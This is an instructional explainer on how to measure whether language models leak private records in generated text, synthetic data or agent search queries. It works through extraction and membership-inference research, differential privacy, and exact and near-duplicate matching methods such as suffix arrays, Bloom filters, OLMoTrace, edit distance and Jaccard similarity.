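# Measuring leakage of private records in text and queries written by language models

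## Private records and the ways they reappear in generated text

Language models sometimes reproduce text that somebody expected to stay private. A *private record* is a single item in a collection of such text, such as an email archive, a set of medical notes, a chat history or a search log. *Leakage* occurs when generated text reveals something about a private record because that record was in the model's training data or in its context, the input it processes when generating text. To measure leakage, a checker compares the model's output with the records and decides whether a resemblance is a disclosure or a coincidence.

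Take an invented record, R, of the kind a health chatbot might log:

> Maria Keller, 47, asked on 3 March how to stop taking sertraline after her divorce.

Sertraline is a common antidepressant. In fifteen words R ties a named woman to a medicine, a date and a divorce.

### How a model comes to repeat a record

A language model works on tokens, small units of text that can be words, parts of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding rule picks one, appends it, and the cycle repeats. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text each time. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, sometimes only among the k most probable tokens. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, write the probability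 of a whole continuation y₁, …, yₙ after a prompt p as a product:

q(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × q(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability that a model generates a whole sentence is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks fast. A model that gives each token of a 20-token sentence a probability of 0.9 produces the whole sentence in about 12% of attempts. At 0.5 per token, it does so about once in a million attempts.

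Developers first pre-train a model on very large, mostly public text collections, adjusting its parameters to better predict each next token. They may then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller collection for a particular job. Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* that fine-tuning collections are more likely to contain text nobody meant to publish, and that models are most likely to memorize the last examples in training. A clinic's chat logs, for example, would usually enter during fine-tuning.

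Inan, Ramadan and colleagues (2021) observe in *Training Data Leakage Analysis in Language Models* that some reproduction of training text is unavoidable, because any useful model must predict some of its training tokens correctly. Nobody minds if a model completes "thank you" with "very much". A model has memorized a training sequence only if it assigns the sequence a higher probability than general predictability can explain. Extraction is getting the model to output a memorized sequence. Cooper and colleagues distinguish memorization from extraction because a model can encode text that no practical number of prompts would extract. They calculate that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book can be extracted with 100,000 queries.

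A record in the training data is a *member*, and any other record is a *non-member*. Cooper and colleagues also count near-duplicates as members, since a model trained on a copy of R with the date written "March 3" has in effect been trained on R. Membership inference means guessing from a model or its outputs whether a given record was a member. The simplest method flags any text to which the model assigns a high probability. Smith and colleagues report that this does little better than chance, because short, ordinary sentences get high probabilities even when they weren't in the training data. Attacks work better when they subtract the score that a reference model, trained on similar data, gives the same text. Failing to extract R from a model is not evidence that R was absent from its training data.

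In 2019, Carlini and colleagues introduced canaries, artificial records that a tester plants in the training data to look for traces of them later. In 2021, Carlini and other co-authors extracted training text from GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on 40 GB of web pages. Smith and colleagues put the number of memorized sequences extracted at about 600. Inan and colleagues studied models trained on users' own messages and counted how many different users had written each fragment that a model completed correctly.

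Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. *Synthetic Query Generation for Privacy-Preserving Deep Retrieval Systems* (Carranza, Kurakin and colleagues, 2023) defines a randomised training procedure M as (ε, δ)-differentially private if P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ for any set S of possible results and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one data point. Smaller values of ε and δ mean a stricter limit. The usual method caps each example's influence on every training update and then adds random noise, which lowers the model's quality. The US standards agency NIST finalised guidelines on judging DP claims in 2025, but they offer no simple rule for how much quality to give up. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a one-billion-parameter model, describes training with ε at most 2. At that setting, adding or removing one unit of training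 text can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 7.4, leaving aside a tiny δ. Google's team prompted the model with openings from roughly a million training samples and detected no memorization, but the model performs only about as well as non-private ones from five years earlier. Each unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated copies count separately. If R appeared in ten sequences, the bound covering all ten would have ε = 20, a factor of nearly 500 million, which would give Maria Keller very little protection.

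### Three routes from record to output

The most familiar route is a trained model answering prompts. A company fine-tunes a chatbot on its support logs, which include R, and a user, on purpose or by accident, types something that leads the model to reproduce R. How often this happens depends heavily on the prompt. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, checked the outputs of three open models against their complete training corpora. When the prompt was the first 50 tokens of a training document, 9.0 to 13.6% of outputs contained a run of at least 50 tokens from the corpus. When the prompts were everyday sentences, the share was 0.4 to 0.9%. With no prompt, the share for one of the models, OLMo 3, was 41.4%, and most of the long matches the researchers inspected were coding exercises and code.

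Leakage of medical text also depends on what the prompt contains. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) measured how much of a generated note matched the patient's training notes word for word, in runs of 30 tokens. The share was 4.8% when the prompt held only public information and 85.6% when it also held details of the visit, the main complaint and the history of the illness. An attacker with all those details already knows a good deal about the patient.

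*Position* (2025) argues that privacy is about more than memorization, and that verbatim regurgitation of pre-training data is an overstated threat because exact extraction usually requires repeated text and modern pre-training repeats little. That seems fair for a web page that appeared once among trillions of tokens, but the argument is much weaker when a developer fine-tunes a model on a small private collection over several passes.

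A trained model can also write text for release. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a model on private records and publish only the *synthetic data* it generates to stand in for them. The same method works for search queries. Carranza and colleagues fine-tuned models to write a plausible query for a given document, so that engineers could train a retrieval system without using real people's queries. In their test, the model leaked 67% of the secret digit strings they had planted ten times each when they trained without DP, and none with DP at ε = 16. Releasing only synthetic text is somewhat safer because outsiders never get to prompt the model. But in *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) could tell from synthetic text alone, better than chance, which of their planted records had been used in training. Their attacks reached an AUC of 0.71 on film reviews and 0.66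 on news articles. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

An agent is a language model that can take actions such as searching the web, and it may read private documents before it does so. If an agent reads R and then sends a search engine Maria Keller's name and the name of her medicine, whoever runs or monitors that search engine now has both. This leak comes from the agent's context and can happen even if R was never in the training data, so neither cleaning the training corpus nor training with DP would prevent it. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for such leaks, including those where each query looks harmless but the queries together reveal private information.

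In late 2025, the consultants Jason Packer and Slobodan Manić found entries that strongly resembled ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console, which shows website owners the Google searches for which their pages appeared, according to heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console*. TechSpot reported that OpenAI acknowledged a routing glitch that affected a small number of searches and said it had fixed the problem.

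### Five outputs and three questions

Suppose a checker holds R and comes across five pieces of generated text.

| Output | Text | Words shared with R |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Maria Keller, 47, asked on 3 March how to stop taking sertraline after her divorce." | 15 |
| B | "Maria Keller, 48, asked on 3 March how to stop using sertraline after the divorce." | 12 |
| C | "A newly divorced woman in her late forties wants to come off her antidepressant." | 2 |
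| D | "Maria Keller sertraline withdrawal" | 3 |
| E | "How do I stop taking sertraline?" | 4 |

**How similar are the texts?** A is a verbatim match. B is a near-verbatim match, with three words changed, including the age. C is a paraphrase that shares only the words "her" and "to" with R. A checker who looks for only one kind of similarity can miss a shift to another. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes an attempt to suppress memorized text in Pythia-2.8B, an open model. At a weak setting, exact reproduction fell, but the share of outputs that were close in meaning to the training text without copying it rose from 0.307 to 0.356. The similarity score behind those figures cannot separate leaked information from ordinary resemblance, so the rise may not mean that more information leaked.

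**Did the record cause the output?** Anyone who takes sertraline might type E, and a model could produce it without ever having processed R. Even A is weaker evidence than it seems, because if a user pastes R into the prompt and asks for it back, a capable model can return a perfect copy without having been trained on R. Cooper and colleagues ran this test on 3,000 passages from the training data and 3,000 that were not in it, and the model repeated both sets at the same rate.

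Short matches are also weak evidence that training on a passage caused the model to reproduce it. Given 50-token openings from Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of training passages. Cooper and colleagues set the false-positive rate at 1.84%, using passages dated after the training cutoff. About a quarter of the apparent extraction rate was therefore what the model would achieve on text it had not been trained on. For 50-token continuations, the extraction rate was 0.74% and the false-positive rate was 0.04%. R probably falls between those two lengths, though its name, age and date make it much harder to guess than an average sentence.

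The direct way to test whether R caused the output is to train the model with and without R and compare how likely each version is to produce it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) explains that this is impractical for production models because it requires several extra models for every sequence under test. Testers mostly use *matched controls* instead, which are non-members chosen in the same way as the records under test. The comparison takes far less computation for an agent, since the checker can delete R from the folder and run the agent again a few times.

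**Did the output reveal anything sensitive?** E is closer to R by word count than C or D, yet it discloses nothing about Maria Keller. D links her name to her medicine in four words. C contains no name, so the harm depends on who reads it. A colleague who knows of one recent divorce in the office may be able to identify her from C alone. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about a score that runs from 0 (no overlap in characters) to 1 (a perfect copy). Even a score of 0.1 can be a privacy risk, because the last three characters of an email address, such as ".nl", can reveal the country where a person lives. Long verbatim matches, in contrast, are often harmless. Most of those that Barmina and colleagues found in unprompted text were licences, code, templates and old newspaper notices, which are not private.

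A model can also output correct, sensitive information about a person without leaking it from the training data. When prompts contained little about the patient, the models in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* identified sensitive diagnoses about equally well for patients inside and outside the training data; AUC differed by 0.000 to 0.024. The models probably relied on correlations across the population, such as between a medicine and the illness it treats. A correct guess may harm the patient as much as a leak would, but deleting the patient's record from the training data would not have prevented it.

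### What the checker has to work with

Directly comparing outputs with private records requires access to both. A checker who also has the model can compute the probability it assigns to a private record R and try prompts that no user has tried yet.

Synthetic text alone gives weaker evidence of leakage than access to the model. Meeus and colleagues used two methods that need only the text. One fits a simple word-sequence model to the text and computes a record's probability under that model. The other averages the record's similarity to its closest synthetic neighbours. A planted record had to occur eight times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the text as it was from the model itself. So the model may have memorized R even if a check of the released text finds nothing, and publishing the model later would be a new risk. Inan and colleagues considered an intermediate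 case, in which an attacker gets only the top few predictions for each next token, without probabilities. This is closer to what a predictive keyboard shows.

Without the records, nobody can compute similarity to them. The consultants who found the stray queries thought the entries looked like prompts but had no chat logs to compare them with. Anyone outside the company that trained a model is normally in the same position. Barmina and colleagues could only test models whose complete training data is public, which rules out most models with downloadable weights, and indexing one corpus took them 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time. A checker without records can still scan outputs for names, medicines and phone numbers, but cannot tell a real Maria Keller from an invented one. A checker who does hold the records may be barred from reading them. For such cases, Inan and colleagues suggest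 that the software report only the length of each leaked fragment, how many users wrote it, and how improbable it is under a public model.

Without the outputs, an evaluator can use the model and the records to determine what could leak, but not what did. This matters most for agents, because their queries end up in another party's logs. A company that kept no copy of the queries can rerun its agent on the same documents, but the agent may well send different ones.

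## Exact matching against the private records

A checker who has both the outputs and the private records can start with the simplest test, searching the outputs for passages that appear word for word in a record. The test doesn't require access to the model, and anyone allowed to read the record can easily confirm a match by comparing the two texts.

### The search step by step

The checker first normalises the outputs and the records in the same way, usually by converting everything to lower case, reducing each run of whitespace to a single space and deleting punctuation. R becomes "maria keller 47 asked on 3 march how to stop taking sertraline after her divorce". Without this step, a difference of one capital letter or extra space would prevent a match. Normalisation can also create false matches. Deleting punctuation turns "2.5 mg" into "25 mg", so a checker of medical notes should probably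 keep decimal points.

Next, the checker splits the text into units, which can be words, tokens or characters. A run of n consecutive units is an *n-gram*. R has 15 words, so it has 11 five-word n-grams, starting with "maria keller 47 asked on" and "keller 47 asked on 3". The checker then builds an index, a data structure for quickly finding where a run of text occurs. A separator between records prevents a match from spanning two records.

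For each word in the output, the checker then finds the longest run of words that starts there and occurs in any record. It drops runs that lie inside a longer matching run and keeps the rest, which are called *maximal spans*. For B, the longest maximal span is "asked on 3 march how to stop". The checker reports its length, seven words, and the record it came from.

| Output | Longest run shared with R | Length in words | Whole output occurs in R? |
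|---|---|---|---|
| A | the whole sentence | 15 | Yes |
| B | "asked on 3 march how to stop" | 7 | No |
| C | no run of even two words | – | No |
| D | "maria keller" | 2 | No |
| E | "stop taking sertraline" | 3 | No |

E scores higher than D, even though E is harmless and D reveals the name from the beginning of R and the medicine from near the end. D skips the nine words between them, so very little of it counts as copying. No minimum match length can fix this, because any minimum low enough to flag D also flags E.

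The last column of the table is the basis of a second common measure, the full-match ratio, which Barmina and colleagues define as the share of outputs that occur in full in a training document. It is an awkward measure for privacy. If a model writes "Here is the entry:" and then all of R, the leak is not counted, because the output as a whole does not occur in any record. The ratio also counts trivial outputs, and most of the full matches from everyday prompts were short texts such as "Thank you!".

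It is often more useful to ask how much of the record has come out. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, use a score that could serve this purpose, although they designed it to check whether test questions for language models had ended up in web text. They take every 50-character stretch of a question, starting at each word, and calculate

η = (stretches that occur in the corpus) / (all stretches).

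They call a question clean if η is below 20% and dirty if it is 80% or more. If we replaced the question with a private record and the corpus with the model's outputs, η would be the share of the record that the model has reproduced. But 50 characters is long for a record like R. B would score zero because its longest run in common with R is only about 30 characters.

### N-gram sets and suffix arrays

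The simplest index is a lookup table of all the n-grams in the records for one fixed n. Lookups are fast and exact, and each entry can include the numbers of the records it came from. The drawback is that n is fixed. With n = 5, B produces three overlapping hits, which the checker has to join to recover the seven-word run, and E produces none. The table also becomes very large for big collections. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) puts the size of a five-token table for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens at 28 TB, and the size grows almost exponentially with n.

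Their search engine, infini-gram, uses a *suffix array* instead, which handles runs of any length. A suffix is the stretch of text from some position to the end, so R has 15 of them, one starting at each word. To build the array, a program sorts the suffixes alphabetically and stores only their starting positions. For R the order begins

- 6 ("3 march how to stop…")
- 3 ("47 asked on 3…")
- 13 ("after her divorce")
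- 4 ("asked on 3 march…")

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this order, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary. The program finds the first and last occurrences by repeatedly halving the list, and their positions give the count. For a phrase of length L in a collection of N tokens, the search time grows as L + log N. Halving a list of a trillion entries down to one takes about 40 steps.

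Infini-gram's index uses seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for a pointer to it. For the same 1.4 trillion tokens, it takes up about 10 TB, roughly a third of the size of the five-token table. Counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, and the index can stay on disk.

Private collections are usually much smaller. A clinic with a million messages the length of R would have about 25 million tokens, and its index would take less than 200 MB. At that size a suffix array is the obvious choice, since it makes no errors and identifies the matching record. The index contains the full text, so the clinic must protect it as carefully as the records.

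Xu and colleagues compress the index for very large collections. Their FM-index keeps only every 32nd pointer and replaces the text with the character before each suffix, listed in the sorted order of the suffixes. This order groups repeated characters together, which makes them easy to compress, and the program can still reconstruct the original text. The index is 0.44 times the size of the text, compared with about six times for an ordinary suffix array over the same bytes, but searches are slower. Counting a short phrase takes up to 0.4 seconds, and a 1,000-character passage took 8 seconds in one corpus and 25 in another.

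### Bloom filters

A *Bloom filter* saves far more space by not storing the text. It consists of a row of m bits, all initially 0, and k hash functions. Each hash function converts an n-gram into a position in the row. The positions look random, but the same n-gram always gets the same ones. To store an n-gram, the program computes its k positions and sets those bits to 1. To look one up, it computes the positions again and checks whether all k bits are 1.

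A Bloom filter never reports a stored n-gram as absent. Storing an n-gram sets its k bits to 1, nothing resets them to 0, and a lookup checks the same k bits, so a single 0 proves that the program never stored that n-gram.

False alarms happen because n-grams share bits. Suppose k = 3 and "asked on 3 march how" sets bits 4, 19 and 27. A new n-gram with positions 4, 27 and 31 will look familiar if some other record has set bit 31. To estimate how often this happens, suppose the program has stored N different n-grams, and so has set a bit kN times. Each time, a given bit had a probability of 1 − 1/m of being left alone. It is therefore still 0 with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kN), or about e^(−kN/m). The filter wrongly flags a new n-gram if all k of its bits are 1:

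false-positive rate ≈ (1 − e^(−kN/m))^k

This is very slightly too low, because it treats the bits as independent. The rate is lowest when k is about (m/N) × ln 2, at which point half the bits are 1 and the rate is (1/2)^k. Solving for the memory gives the formula that Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, use to size their filter, where f is the false-positive rate the designer is willing to accept:

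m = −N × ln f / (ln 2)²

A Bloom filter with a false positive rate of 1% needs 9.6 bits per n-gram, however long the n-gram is. Each tenfold cut in the rate takes another 4.8 bits per n-gram. Broder and Mitzenmacher judge in *Network Applications of Bloom Filters* that the savings in space often outweigh the false positives when the designer controls their rate. That seems right for leak checks, where a false positive means one more lookup in a slower index.

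Some designs save more space by storing fewer n-grams, but they can miss copies. Ippolito and colleagues needed 40.5 GB to store all the 10-token n-grams in the Pile, an 800 GB text collection, but only 1.6 GB when they left out those that weren't repeated. This makes sense for web text, because models mostly memorize what they have seen many times. But a private record may occur only once, and the filter would then contain none of it.

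In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) instead cut the Pile into non-overlapping 50-character blocks and stored only those in a filter. The filter takes up 27 GB, or 3% of the size of the data, whereas comparable suffix arrays and full-text indexes take up 180 to 190%. Any copied passage of at least 99 characters must contain one complete block, but a shorter one may fall across two blocks and contain neither. R is 83 characters long, so if it sits in the middle of a longer document, a perfect copy of R alone would go undetected in 16 of the 50 ways the blocks can line up with it.

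Marone and Van Durme set their false-positive rate at one in 1,000 and measured a rate of 0.7 in 1,000 on newspaper articles published after the Pile was complete. No two false hits combined to form a longer run. Some hits were coincidental matches with text that really is in the Pile, such as a 50-character string that is little more than the name "National Counterintelligence and Security Center".

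A Bloom filter can't identify the record behind a hit. *StarCoder* (2023), which describes a model for writing code, works around this by using a 26 GB filter to quickly flag possible copies and then a full search index to find the source. A Bloom filter also contains no readable text, so a company could give it to an outside auditor without handing over the records. But anyone with the filter can still test guesses about Maria Keller, and if it holds every n-gram, they can extend a known phrase one word at a time until they have rebuilt the document. Marone and Van Durme's separate blocks make this much harder, because the attacker has to guess 50 characters at once.

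### Tracing spans with OLMoTrace and SimpleTrace

Someone using a suffix array or a Bloom filter still needs a way to choose which matches are worth reviewing. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built for this at the Allen Institute for AI. The tool highlights passages in answers from the institute's OLMo models that occur verbatim in the model's training data, which contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

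**Finding the spans.** OLMoTrace finds the longest match from each position in the output with a single lookup in a suffix array, rather than trying longer and longer runs until one fails. It searches for all the text from that position to the end of the output. If that text isn't in the index, the search ends where it would belong in the sorted order, and the longest match must be with one of the two neighbouring entries. For B, the text from the fourth word on is "asked on 3 march how to stop using…". It belongs right after R's "asked on 3 march how to stop taking…", and the two share their first seven words.

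For an output of L tokens, the tool keeps 0.05 × L spans, rounded up. It chooses those with the lowest *unigram probability*, which is the product of the frequencies of the span's tokens in the training data. This favours spans that are long or contain rare words. For example, if "Maria" is one word in 20,000 and "Keller" is one in 100,000, then "Maria Keller" has a unigram probability of 1 in 2 billion. If "how", "to" and "stop" are one word in 1,000, 50 and 5,000, then "how to stop" comes to 1 in 250 million, so the name ranks as rarer even though it has fewer words. The developers first ranked spans by length. When they switched to unigram probability, the share of answers for which the top document was relevant rose from 57.1% to 64.3%, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

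The tool fetches up to 10 documents for each span, choosing at random if there are more. It merges overlapping spans into one highlight and ranks the documents by how well their topic fits the conversation. Each output token requires about 960 disk reads, and the whole search takes 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a retrieved document as the cause of the output.

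Two of these limits are reasonable for a screen that people have to read but risky for a leak check. A 20-token output keeps only one span, so a long copied phrase can displace a name that also matched. If a sentence appears in one private email and on 30 public web pages, a random sample of 10 documents may well leave out the email. A checker with a small collection can keep every span and every source.

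Barmina and colleagues needed to check thousands of outputs. The code for OLMoTrace's search isn't public, so they wrote a batch version, SimpleTrace. It follows the same steps, except that a match may continue past the end of a sentence and must be at least four tokens long. SimpleTrace also looks up the whole output to detect full matches.

SimpleTrace's merging rule is also stricter. Suppose one record contains "stop taking sertraline", another contains "taking sertraline daily", and a model writes "stop taking sertraline daily". OLMoTrace would merge the two overlapping spans and highlight a phrase that appears in neither record. SimpleTrace merges them only if the combined phrase also occurs in the corpus. On the 52 TB index of Dolma 3, the roughly six trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3, SimpleTrace traced 64 texts in 7.4 seconds, while the researchers' reconstruction of OLMoTrace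 took 141 seconds.

The validation of SimpleTrace used 90 documents from three corpora, with four queries from each: the document itself, up to 1,000 tokens, and 128-token extracts from its start, middle and end. SimpleTrace found the exact text for all 360 queries and retrieved the original document for 357. The other three texts each occurred in more than 10 documents, and every document SimpleTrace retrieved for them contained the text. The search evidently works for long, unaltered copies, but the test included no altered copies, and three quarters of its queries were about five times as long as R.

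SimpleTrace reports the average longest span, which is the mean length of the longest match in each output. It computes this only from the spans left after the rarity cut, so a long run of very common words could in principle be excluded.

### How long a match must be

Short matches are common. Marone and Van Durme found that 79% of the 10-character strings in a large part of the Pile occurred more than once. The share fell to 7.5% for 25 characters and 1.6% for 50 characters, or about eight words. Barmina and colleagues found that even sentences that did not occur as a whole in the training data shared runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average. The longest run was 49 tokens.

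Researchers use different minimum lengths for a match. Ippolito and colleagues chose 10 tokens to be safe, and accepted that this also catches "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" and some long names. Barmina and colleagues count matches of 50 tokens or more, and cite another definition that counts a sequence as memorized if the model reproduces at least 32 tokens.

R is only about 25 tokens long, so a minimum match length of 32 or 50 tokens would miss output A, a perfect copy of a private record. Those thresholds come from work on web-scale corpora, where trillions of tokens make chance matches more likely. The clinic has 25 million tokens, about 240,000 times fewer than Dolma 3, so a much lower minimum should work. How much lower depends on how often comparable text from outside the records matches by chance, which the clinic can measure with matched controls.

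The unit used for the minimum match length also matters. Ippolito and colleagues note that the vocabulary of GPT-Neo, one of the models they tested, was built for English, so words in other languages break into more tokens. A 10-token minimum may cover eight words of English but only four or five of Czech. Even in English, "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious" meets the 10-token minimum by itself. A minimum length is hard to interpret unless the checker states whether it counts words, tokens or characters, and which tokeniser produced the tokens.

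Raising the minimum match length does not remove boilerplate, because licences, legal disclaimers and email signatures are long. In Common Pile, a corpus of openly licensed English text, the opening of a typical long match occurred between 10 and 149 times, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Another option is to ignore any span that occurs in many records. Liu and colleagues tried this in OLMoTrace, with a limit of 10 occurrences, but dropped it because so many documents in the training data are duplicates.

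Treating repeated text as boilerplate is even less reliable for private records. An email quoted in a dozen replies occurs a dozen times, and that repetition makes a model more likely to memorize it. Counting the people who wrote a passage, as Inan and colleagues did, works better than counting copies because it distinguishes a disclaimer that hundreds of employees send from one woman's message copied through a long thread. A personal signature with a mobile number is still hard to classify because it is both boilerplate and private.

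### Copies that exact search misses

A search over tokens can miss an exact copy of a text, because a tokeniser may split the same word differently after a space than at the start of a line. To check that their test prompts were not already in the training data, Barmina and colleagues looked up each sentence under both tokenisations of its first word. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by indexing raw bytes.

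Formatting can also hide a copy. Normalisation handles capitals, curly quotation marks and the ">" signs that email programs put in front of quoted lines. It doesn't rejoin "sertra-" and "line" where a line break has split the word, or recognise "3/3" as 3 March. A change of layout disrupts matching more. If a model turns R into the form "Name: Maria Keller. Age: 47. Date: 3 March. Medicine: sertraline.", the form reveals nearly everything in R, but the longest run it shares with R is two words, one fewer than the harmless E shares.

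Substituted words break up matches in the same way. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. With windows of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed item, OLMoTrace did better than a rival method. With windows of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than the rival on a measure that reaches 100% when the true source always ranks first. The new names split the copied code into shorter pieces, which also appeared in many unrelated files.

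How much a changed word shortens the matching runs depends on its position. Replacing the first word of R leaves a matching run of 14 words, while replacing the eighth leaves two runs of seven, although each version differs from R by only one word.

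## Near-duplicate matching

Near-duplicate matching scores how much of a record remains in an output. A changed word lowers the score but doesn't end the comparison, as it would in exact matching. The checker sets a threshold and counts every output that scores above it as a near-verbatim match. Several scores are in common use, and they can give very different results for the same text.

A passage has far too many near copies to add them all to an exact index. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) counts the variants of a 50-token passage for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. There are about 1.6 million with at most one token replaced, and 1.25 trillion with at most two.

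### Counting edits

*Hamming distance* is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. B differs from R in its third, eleventh and fourteenth words ("48" for "47", "using" for "taking" and "the" for "her"), so the distance is 3. The measure fails when a model adds or drops a word. If it writes "Ms Maria Keller, 47, asked on 3 March how to stop taking sertraline after her", it copies 14 of R's 15 words, but each is one position later than in R. The Hamming distance is therefore 15, the same as for an unrelated text.

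*Levenshtein distance*, or edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. For the "Ms" version it is 2, one insertion at the start and one deletion at the end. A program finds it by filling in a table, where D(i, j) is the distance between the first i words of one text and the first j words of the other. The borders are D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, and every other entry is

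D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

Here c is 0 if the two words are the same and 1 if they differ. The last entry is the distance between the full texts, which is 3 for R and B. For texts of equal length, this distance never exceeds the Hamming distance.

The same table works for tokens or characters. In characters, B is six edits from R: one for the age, three for "using" and two for "the". To compare texts of different lengths, checkers usually divide the distance by the length of the longer text. B's distance is then 3/15 = 20% in words but 6/80 = 7.5% in characters, so with a limit of 10%, B would match R by characters but not by words. Small changes add little to the character distance, even when they alter an age or a dose. Token distances depend on the tokeniser, since replacing a drug name that it splits into four tokens can count as four edits.

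Ippolito and colleagues print a formula called "EditSim" that measures normalised character distance, not similarity, so it is 0 for a perfect copy and rises as the texts diverge. Testing a borrowed formula on two identical texts before using it would reveal this kind of mismatch.

Edit distance also needs texts of similar length. If a 300-word answer contains a perfect copy of R, the two are 285 insertions apart, a distance of 95%. The fix is to compare R with stretches of the answer about as long as R and keep the lowest distance.

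An exact index can find the stretches worth comparing. If a copy of an n-word record contains e edits, they split the record into at most e + 1 untouched pieces. Together these pieces hold at least n − e words, so the longest has at least (n − e)/(e + 1). Any copy of R with up to three edits therefore contains at least three consecutive words of R. Looking up every three-word run in the output will find all such copies. It will also find plenty of harmless text containing "how to stop", most of which the edit distance then rejects.

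### Words in the same order

The *longest common subsequence* (LCS) of two texts is the longest list of words that occur in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is the LCS length divided by the record's length, and ranges from 0 to 1. B keeps 12 of R's words in order and scores 0.80.

This score is less sensitive to changes in layout than the longest exact run is. The form "Name: Maria Keller. Age: 47. Date: 3 March. Medicine: sertraline." has six of R's words in order and scores 0.40, while the harmless E has four and scores 0.27.

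LCS can overstate leakage in long outputs. A 500-word story about something else could easily contain "asked", "on", "how", "to", "stop", "after" and "her" in that order, scattered over several paragraphs. It would score 0.47, more than the form.

*Near-verbatim recall* avoids this by counting only words in long enough blocks. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, devised it to measure how much of a book a model had reproduced. The procedure has four steps:

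1. Find the longest run of words that the two texts share, then repeat the search to the left and right of it. This gives a list of matching blocks in order.
2. Merge neighbouring blocks if the gap between them is at most two words in each text and the two gaps differ by at most one word. Discard blocks with fewer than 20 matching words.
3. Merge again, now allowing gaps of up to 10 words that differ by at most three. Discard blocks with fewer than 100 matching words.
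4. Add up the matching words in the remaining blocks and divide by the length of the reference text.

near-verbatim recall = (retained matching words) / (words in the reference)

The method doesn't count words in the gaps between matching passages, even after it merges those passages. It also misses passages that the model reproduces out of order. A low ratio can still represent a lot of text. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored only 4.0% on the first Harry Potter book, but that 4.0% was about 3,200 words.

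R has 15 words, so even a perfect copy of it fails at step 2. Barmina and colleagues made the minimums depend on length. The first is 15% of the words in the output, with a lower limit of 2 and an upper limit of 20. The second is 35%, with limits of 4 and 100. For a 15-word text, the minimums are two and five words, and the permitted gaps shrink to one and two words. B splits into blocks of two, seven, two and one words, each separated by a single changed word. The blocks all merge, so B retains 12 words and its near-verbatim recall is 12/15 = 0.80.

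Barmina and colleagues divide by the length of the output instead of the reference, which suits their question of how much of a model's writing is copied but not a search for leaked records. In a 45-word answer, the second minimum is 16 words, so the procedure would discard a perfect copy of R. A clinic should base both the minimums and the division on the length of the record.

Even then, the score is a weak indicator of harm. The form retains the name, age and date (five words) but loses "sertraline" because that word stands alone, so it scores 5/15 = 0.33. "How to stop taking sertraline?" gets the same score, although it reveals nothing about anyone.

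### Shared n-grams

Another family of scores ignores the overall order and compares sets of short runs. In this context the usual name for an n-gram is a *shingle*. The *Jaccard similarity* of two texts is the number of different shingles they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

R and B each have 11 five-word shingles and share only three: "asked on 3 march how", "on 3 march how to" and "3 march how to stop". The union has 11 + 11 − 3 = 19 shingles, so the Jaccard similarity is 3/19, or about 0.16. The two texts have little in common by this measure, even though 80% of R is intact by edit distance.

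The scores differ because changing one word can alter five shingles, and each altered shingle counts twice, once as a shingle missing from B and once as a new one absent from R. Changes that are spread out lower the Jaccard similarity most. If the three changed words had been the first three in R, the edit distance would still be 20%, but the Jaccard similarity would be 8/14, or 0.57.

Shorter shingles tolerate more differences between texts. The similarity of R and B is 0.24 with three-word shingles, 0.50 with seven-character shingles and 0.61 with five-character shingles. *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter, recommends five characters for emails and nine for long documents such as research articles, so that any given shingle is unlikely to appear in any given document. If shingles are too short, unrelated texts get high similarity scores.

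Jaccard similarity also falls when one text is much longer than the other. A 300-word answer has 296 five-word shingles, so if it contains a perfect copy of R, the similarity is at most about 11/296, or 0.04, a quarter of B's score. *Containment* corrects for this by dividing the number of shared shingles by the number in the record alone, which gives 11/11 = 1. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, removed near-duplicates with a Jaccard threshold of 0.8. A containment test then still found that 180 of 2,944 sampled documents, about 6%, were at least half contained in the training portion of the corpus.

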